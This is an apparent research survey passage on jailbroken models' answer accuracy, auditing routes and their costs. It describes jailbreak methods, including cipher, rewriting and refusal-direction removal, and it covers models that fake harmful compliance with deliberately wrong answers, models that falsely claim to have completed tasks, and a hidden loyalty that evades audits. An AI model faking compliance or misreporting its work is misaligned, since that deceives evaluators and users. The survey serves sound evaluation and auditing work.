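Comparing the probabilities of candidate answers produces a winner even when the model does not know the right answer. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states away from refusal on questions about events after its training data ended, most of the refusals turned into confident wrong answers. An auditor can test the comparison on similar questions with known answers. An explanation or a set of instructions has no short list of candidates to compare, so the auditor has to get the model to write it and then check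 whether it is correct.

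## Whether jailbroken answers are correct

A jailbroken model can give a full but wrong answer. The jailbreak may distort the question or make it harder to answer, and some models deliberately give false answers to requests they consider harmful.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. They define the loss as:

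jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

- B is the accuracy of the original model, before anyone made it refuse.
- J is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers.

For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems. Suppose researchers make it refuse such problems, and a jailbreak then gets it to answer 500 out of 1,000, 400 of them correctly. J is 400/500, or 80 percent, so the tax is (93.9 − 80) / 93.9, or about 15 percent. The number of correct answers falls much further, from 939 to 400, because the model still refuses half of the problems.

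The tax can understate the loss of knowledge on multiple-choice questions. The same model originally answered 79.2 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. If a jailbreak reduced it to guessing among four options, it would still get 25 percent right, and the tax would be 68 percent rather than 100 percent. The tax will also be too low if the jailbroken model answers the easier questions and refuses the harder ones.

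### Harmless questions that models refuse

It takes an expert to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and researchers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse maths and biology questions with known answers. They used a system prompt to tell some Llama 3.1 models not to answer, and fine-tuned others on refusals.

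For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training to produce refusals. They had GPT-4o reword maths problems to involve crimes such as smuggling, without changing the numbers or the solution, and Claude refused 93 percent of them. As a control, they made another version about harmless subjects such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if Claude solved the harmless version, so that errors caused by bad rewording would not be blamed on the jailbreak.

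The researchers tried eight kinds of jailbreak. The one that reduced accuracy most had another language model rewrite the request until the target replied. On the grade-school problems, its tax (the share of accuracy lost) reached 91 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy fell from 94 to about 8 percent. Cancelling the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the model could still solve the problems. Fine-tuning the model to answer again reduced accuracy only a little, as did giving it many worked examples.

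A jailbreak's success rate was a poor guide to how much it reduced accuracy. Worked examples preserved accuracy, but the 70B model answered fewer than 20 percent of the biology questions. With two rewriting methods, Claude answered more than 99 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 percent.

The jailbreak tax was about as high for most attacks on the 405-billion-parameter Llama as on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. It also didn't consistently rise with problem difficulty, since the rewriting attacks reduced accuracy more on grade-school maths than on competition problems.

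Some of this loss may come from changes to the questions rather than from the model. Nikolić and colleagues worried that a rewriting attack could drop information needed for the solution, so they also tested a version with instructions to leave the question intact. No model can solve a problem that is missing a necessary number, which may be one reason larger models didn't help.

### Losses in more capable models

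A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller jailbreak tax in the company's most capable models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They also tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, with its written reasoning set to maximum effort.

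The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks. The second column shows how much accuracy without a jailbreak rose, averaged across the models, when they reasoned before answering.

| Questions | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 points | 82.2% → 55.1% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
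| Laboratory protocols | 6.8 points | 53.7% → 37.5% | 68.5% → 64.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Virology | 7.5 points | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 63.8% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| DNA cloning | 17.2 points | 57.6% → 39.7% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.7 points | 64.6% → 39.1% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

The paper reports that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points, or 33.1 percent of its original accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.1 points, or 7.7 percent. The relative losses are closest to the jailbreak tax, although Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over all questions, including any the model fails to answer.

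Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss comes from the DNA cloning questions. Without them, its average loss is 2.9 points. The cloning scores are consistent with a set of 33 questions, in which case one answer would change the accuracy by 3 points.

Accuracy generally fell more on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on questions that require recalling facts. Across all models, the relative loss was 21.8 percent on graduate-level science and 12.0 percent on WMDP biology. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because there are only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways, such as length.

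The loss may be even larger when a model carries out a long task. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training did open-ended biology tasks using tools and other AI agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40 percent on average. The researchers adapted the jailbreaks to this setting themselves, so the figure may partly depend on how well they adapted them.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy mainly because they can decode the request. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode ciphers that Opus 4.5 could read. Role-play and other methods without a cipher reduced accuracy only slightly in every model more capable than Haiku. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by only about 2 percent.

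These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because the experiments used different model families and different attacks. None of the 28 jailbreaks uses another language model to rewrite the question, the method that reduced accuracy most in the Llama experiments. It is therefore unclear whether a rewriting attack would reduce a current Claude model's accuracy as much.

Zhu and colleagues may also overstate what a user could recover. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, which a user couldn't do without an answer key. A more important limitation is that the questions were harmless. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers to dangerous questions could still answer ordinary biology questions correctly, so a small drop in accuracy on harmless questions doesn't rule out such errors.

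### Retrained and edited models

Jailbreaks that change a model's weights also differ in how much they damage its answers. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, used three of them on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each produced models that scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance, but accuracy on ordinary questions varied widely. On a set of difficult school science questions, these were the scores for Llama:

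| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards harmful replies | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of harmful replies | 32.5% |

Nikolić and colleagues found only a small loss from fine-tuning, compared with the large one here. They fine-tuned their models on correct answers about the refused subject, which probably explains much of the difference.

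As another side effect of reinforcement learning, the models claimed to have completed tasks they had no means of doing and made up information about things that do not exist. Rewarding a model for complying evidently taught it to answer as if it had complied even when it could not do what was asked. Further training reduced these false claims without restoring the refusals, so a model's willingness to answer harmful requests and its tendency to invent answers can change separately.

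### Deliberately false answers

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found that some models faked harmful answers instead of refusing when given the choice. The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a wrong or useless answer. The prompt included arguments for each option and an example of each.

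Models differed greatly in how often they faked answers, even within a family. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did, while newer and larger Gemini models did so more often than older and smaller ones. Qwen3-32B faked 19 percent of its answers when it reasoned first. The researchers found no general explanation for these differences, and how often a model faked answers did not correlate with how readily it lies under other kinds of pressure.

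These rates do not measure how often models fake answers when they are not offered the choice. However, Panfilov and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of replies that seem to comply with a jailbreak but contain nothing harmful. Such behaviour would make a jailbreak look more successful than it was.

The researchers then instructed models to fake their answers and scored the fakes with eight existing automatic jailbreak graders. More capable models generally produced more convincing fakes. Fakes from Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an average of 0.91 for harmfulness across the graders, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one reply, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, described how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist. Two of the graders were designed to judge the quality of an answer as well as the model's willingness to give it, but they did not reliably detect the fakes either.

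Answers can also be empty rather than false. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to avoid hidden states that a probe associates with harmfulness. These models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, but many of their replies changed the subject, turned into disrupted text or appeared to comply without giving usable instructions.

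### Detecting deliberate errors with a probe

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could recognise the fake answers from the model's hidden states. They trained it on contrastive pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, like those used for the censored-topics probe, and included no harmful requests.

To test the probe against known answers, they reused the reworded maths problems from *The Jailbreak Tax*. They selected problems that a model solved in the harmless version, then showed it the criminal version with an instruction to deceive the user. Some models ignored the instruction and answered correctly. If a model gave a wrong answer to a problem it could solve, the researchers counted the answer as deliberately false. These are the AUCs for telling the two apart:

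| Model | Deliberately false answers | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 165 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 168 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 153 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 143 | 0.94 |
| QwQ-32B | 85 | 85 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron-7B | 11 | 147 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron-14B | 17 | 143 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-32B | 52 | 106 | 0.89 |

The probe worked well only on the three models with 32 billion parameters. The smaller models produced few deliberate errors, so the probe's scores on them are uncertain. All the scores are probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the same problems to choose the best layer and to score the probe.

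On real harmful requests, the probe flagged more than 99 percent of the fake answers from the 32-billion-parameter models and less than 5 percent of their answers to ordinary requests. This comparison is less convincing than the maths test because the two groups of answers differ in subject as well as honesty. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B partly addresses this problem. The probe flagged 96 percent of the model's harmful-sounding answers when the system prompt instructed it to fake them, but classified the model's harmful answers as honest when the prompt instructed it to be safe and honest.

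To test whether the probe was only detecting the instruction to deceive, the researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B to answer criminal maths problems wrongly without being told to. The probe still separated the model's deliberate errors from its correct answers, with an AUC of 0.97. The original QwQ-32B answered about half of the problems falsely, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction in its hidden states moved that share to as high as 96 percent or as low as 5 percent. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model deceives, and steering against it might make some jailbroken answers more accurate.

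After the same fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B often wrote in its reasoning that it would give a false answer, then gave the correct one. The probe, which averages its score over the reasoning and the answer, flagged these correct answers as deceptive. A high score can therefore indicate a plan to deceive that the model did not carry out.

When GPT-5 read the model's reasoning and answer, it matched the hidden-state probe on QwQ-32B and did slightly better on Nemotron-32B. The reasoning often included an explicit intention to deceive. A probe is most useful when the reasoning is hidden or omits that intention.

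### Graders that look up the facts

A grader can also check the claims in an answer against outside sources. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, and checks whether their order makes sense. It then rates whether someone could achieve the stated aim by following the answer.

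The new grader was tested on 154 of the fake answers that Panfilov and colleagues had collected. It accepted 42 percent of them as successful jailbreaks, while five other graders accepted between 57 and 96 percent. Adding web search to a simple grader hardly helped, which suggests that checking each step separately matters more than web access. The new grader's result also depended on the language model behind it, and one combination of model and search tool accepted only 18 percent.

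Nobody confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong. They came from models that had chosen the dishonest option, but such a model may still give a partly correct answer. Some of the 42 percent may therefore be correct verdicts.

The grader also rejected many replies that existing benchmarks count as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 51 percent of the sampled replies from JailbreakBench, 35 percent from WildGuardMix, 22 percent from GPTFuzz and none from a fourth collection. Each sample contained only 49 to 77 replies. Wu and colleagues present the rejections as disagreements rather than proven errors. The grader can also accept a correct answer that is too vague to use, and it cannot distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones.

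### Checking an answer without an answer key

If no published source can confirm a jailbroken answer, an auditor can ask the same question under several unrelated jailbreaks and see whether the answers agree. The strength of agreement as evidence depends on what causes the model's errors.

Suppose two jailbreaks each answer 60 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they agree on the right answer 36 percent of the time and on a wrong one about 5 percent of the time. An answer they agree on is right 87 percent of the time.

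Now suppose the model has a false belief on 30 percent of the questions and gives the same wrong answer to them under both jailbreaks. On the other questions, the errors are random. Each jailbreak is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but answers they agree on are only slightly more reliable, at 63 percent.

Jailbreak experiments do little to show which case is more realistic. Nikolić and colleagues show a maths problem on which several jailbreaks led the same model to a wrong answer, but both they and Zhu and colleagues measured each jailbreak's accuracy separately. Two ciphers may cause similar decoding errors, so it is probably better to compare answers from a cipher and a set of worked examples. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. For example, Qwen3-32B gave varying names for Liu Xiaobo's wife, which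 showed that its answers to that question were unreliable.

An auditor with access to the model's hidden states can also compare the jailbroken answer with a probe's prediction. It is better to train the probe on true answers to similar questions, because a probe trained on jailbroken answers learns their errors too.

A lie-detection probe offers a different kind of evidence by indicating whether the model believes its answer is false. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. In Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, their most complex probe almost perfectly distinguished answers that went against the model's earlier choice from those that didn't. The model's probability of admitting to the change did about as well.

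Such a probe will not flag an honest mistake. Its result may also depend on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. With a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest denials, the probe caught 94 percent of the false ones. When the system prompt identified the user as being on the free tier, where the model did not promote the provider, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model in this role may not "believe" it has a hidden goal. A role-play jailbreak could similarly keep the probe from flagging a statement that the model would treat as false in its usual role.

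Comparing answers across jailbreaks and using a probe to detect lies can complement each other. The comparison can expose random errors, because these usually differ between jailbreaks, and the probe may catch a deliberate falsehood that the model repeats. Neither method detects a false belief that the model holds consistently.

An auditor can estimate how common such errors are by applying the same jailbreaks and probe to questions with known answers. The questions should cover a closely related subject and require a similar amount of reasoning. The model should also refuse them, as it does the criminal maths problems, because harmless questions may not lead it to lie.

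## What each route costs and what access it needs

A jailbreak needs only a way to send text to the model. Reading hidden states requires either the model's weights or a developer willing to share the hidden states, which developers rarely do with outsiders.

### Who can use which route

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access includes the model's replies and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the internals, such as output probabilities or some hidden states. White-box access includes all the hidden states and allows fine-tuning.

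An outside user of a hosted model has black-box access, so jailbreaking is the only option. Some hosts also let users prefill a reply or see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Developers have a reason to restrict these probabilities, which can help outsiders work out a model's size and architecture. The user also has to get past any filters the developer runs alongside the model. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards.

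Outside evaluators get more access than ordinary users, but rarely to hidden states. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave four private testing firms an interface that showed how different stages of its safeguards had responded to each request. OpenAI calls this grey-box access but does not mention hidden states, so the firms could search for jailbreaks more systematically but probably could not train a probe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the independent evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

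*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access for outsiders as highly limited. Outsiders also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. It does specify that a developer's in-house evaluators should have access to hidden states where appropriate. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get the same access. One compromise would be an interface that runs an evaluator's analysis without releasing the weights. Linear probes would suit this well, because the evaluator could send prompts and labels and receive only predictions.

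A developer can use either route but often needs neither, because it can ask a helpful-only version of the model. Developers also read hidden states for other purposes, such as monitoring. In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers monitor GPT-6 Astra's hidden states and pause a reply if harmful content seems likely, so that a second system can check it. Reading hidden states evidently takes little enough computation to do while people are using the model. However, these classifiers detect a type of content and do not recover answers.

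Anyone with open weights can use both routes, and can also edit or fine-tune the model. Sometimes an edited version is already public. Casademunt and colleagues, for example, used versions of the Qwen models from which others had removed the refusal direction.

The main obstacle for holders of open weights is hardware. Casademunt and colleagues limited their white-box tests to models that fit on a single graphics processor. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion parameters would need about 38 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Someone who only wants to jailbreak such a model can pay another company by the token to use a hosted copy.

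### The effort needed to jailbreak a guarded model

Some of the best public figures on effort come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. Its red team, which simulates attackers, looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the team's leader, compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to jailbreak using a public attack the team already knew, while the second took more than seven hours. This matches the 40-fold difference in expert effort in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team had still jailbroken every model it tested.

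The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly by subject. One model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes improved protection mainly to targeted investment by developers, not to smarter models. A question about the average IQ of librarians is therefore probably closer to the 10-minute case, even on a model with strong protection against biological misuse.

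More recent results are mixed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided.

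By September 2026, outside testers were finding less. Anthropic reports that one firm spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Claude Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. Another firm's automated attacker tried 200 queries, half harmful and half dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful uses), and got useful information for only 2. The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock prohibited behaviour without making the model much less capable.

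Such jailbreaks may still exist. OpenAI's own searches found additional ones for GPT-6 Astra, which it then took steps to block. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $400,000. OpenAI was looking for as many weaknesses as it could find, so this is not the price of a single jailbreak. Its testers could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which gave them an advantage over outsiders.

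Once a jailbreak is public, other people can use it with almost no effort or expense. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, which gives the highest discoverability score to techniques that are already public and the lowest to those that take months of specialist work to find.

Known jailbreaks can also stop working. OpenAI tested its models on prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier models. Without external filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the high-risk biology prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent. Probes may need replacing too. OpenAI trains separate activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ, although Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes often transferred from a base model to its chat version.

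Open-weight models remain much easier to jailbreak. Davies reports much less progress on protecting them, because attackers can change the weights and remove any guardrails. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 in computing.

Open models are also not far behind closed ones in capability. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. So if both kinds of model have the information someone wants, that person can often use an open model and avoid the closed model's safeguards.

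### Where the costs fall

| Route | Access needed | Set-up | Cost per question | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreak | Text only | Minutes, if it still works | A long prompt and a reply | Little |
| New jailbreak for a guarded model | Text only | Hours to weeks | A long prompt and a reply | Specialist experience |
| Removing the refusal direction | Weights | Little computing | A normal prompt and reply | Programming |
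| Linear probe | Hidden states | Labels and validation for each property | One short reading | Programming and statistics |
| Activation oracle | Hidden states | Training on many examples for each target model | A reading, a question and a written answer | Machine learning to train it, little to use it |

A simple model shows when a probe saves computing. Suppose an auditor wants the same attribute for M items, such as the average IQ of M occupations. Asking about an item with a jailbreak takes a tokens, including the reply. Reading a hidden state takes b tokens. The probe needs L items labelled by jailbreak, and the auditor reads the hidden states of all M items. The costs are:

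asking = M · a

probing = L · a + M · b

We assume that a = 1,100, b = 6 and L = 150. Six tokens is roughly the length of the neutral sentence that Shrivastava and Holtzman used, and 1,100 allows for a long jailbreak prompt.

| Number of items | Asking | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 209,000 tokens | 166,140 tokens |
| 10,000 | 11,000,000 tokens | 225,000 tokens |

With 190 items, the probe saves about a fifth of the tokens. With 10,000, asking costs 49 times as much as probing. The two costs are equal when:

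M = L · a / (a − b)

The break-even point here is about 151 items. It depends mainly on how many labels the probe needs. The length of the jailbreak hardly matters, since halving a to 550 tokens raises the break-even point only to 152.

Validating the probe can cancel out the tokens it saves on a short list. To check its predictions for the remaining 40 of the 190 items, the auditor would have to jailbreak the model for those too. This adds 44,000 tokens and brings the total to 210,140, slightly more than asking about every item. With 10,000 items, a test set of 200 adds 220,000 tokens, but the total is about 4 percent of the tokens needed to ask about every item.

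Labour usually matters more than tokens. Let J be the cost of finding a jailbreak, V the cost of building and validating a probe, and p the price per token:

asking = J + p · M · a

probing = J + V + p · (L · a + M · b)

J appears in both formulas because the probe's labels come from the jailbreak. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the probe saves less than $11 on 10,000 items. If V is one day of work at $500, the list would need about 457,000 items before the probe paid for itself. At $10 per million tokens, it would need about 46,000.

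A probe avoids the work of jailbreaking only if its labels come from elsewhere, such as a base model or published statistics. It could then save hours of expert work on a guarded model. But outsiders usually can't read the hidden states of guarded models, and the open models whose hidden states they can read are generally easy to jailbreak.

Both routes also produce errors. Suppose that 80 percent of the jailbroken answers are correct within a chosen margin, and that a probe trained on them reproduces 80 percent of them. If the errors are independent and rarely cancel out, about 64 percent of the probe's answers are correct. For 10,000 items, the probe uses about 35 tokens per correct answer and the jailbreak uses 1,375, but the probe gives 3,600 wrong answers, compared with 2,000 from the jailbreak. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, checking all of them takes more than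 800 hours by either route.

### What an activation oracle adds to the cost

An activation oracle takes more computation per question than a linear probe because it is a whole language model. A probe computes a weighted sum, which takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations for a vector of 4,000 numbers. An oracle has to process the hidden states and the question, then run again for each token of its answer. One with 9 billion parameters needs roughly 18 billion operations per token. Anthropic points out that answering one question about a hidden state can take more computation than producing that hidden state did.

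The oracle needs no new labels for a new property. If each question and answer take 60 tokens, it uses M · (b + 60) tokens for M items, or 12,540 for 190 items and 660,000 for 10,000. On these assumptions, it uses fewer tokens than a probe does for lists of up to 2,750 items.

This comparison leaves out the training of the oracle, for which Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples per model. It also leaves out accuracy, which was low when their oracles had to recover specific facts. The auditor would still need some questions with known answers to check the oracle.

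### Knowing what to ask

All these estimates assume that the auditor already knows what to look for. The auditor must choose a property to probe for, or a question to ask through a jailbreak or an activation oracle. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested five black-box methods on a model with a hidden loyalty to a politician. The methods never detected the loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, and detected it in only 0 to 17 percent of attempts when the auditor did know.

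Open refusals make the search easier because they show the auditor where the model is withholding something. The auditor can ask 1,000 ordinary questions, which takes 300,000 tokens at 300 tokens per question and reply, and then use a jailbreak only on the questions the model refuses. This does not work for models that give false answers instead of refusing, as many of the censored Chinese models do.

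Some methods of reading hidden states don't require asking the model a question. Anthropic notes that a sparse autoencoder can, at least in principle, reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, crosscoders found features for alignment with the Chinese government, and these features could suggest which subjects to ask about.
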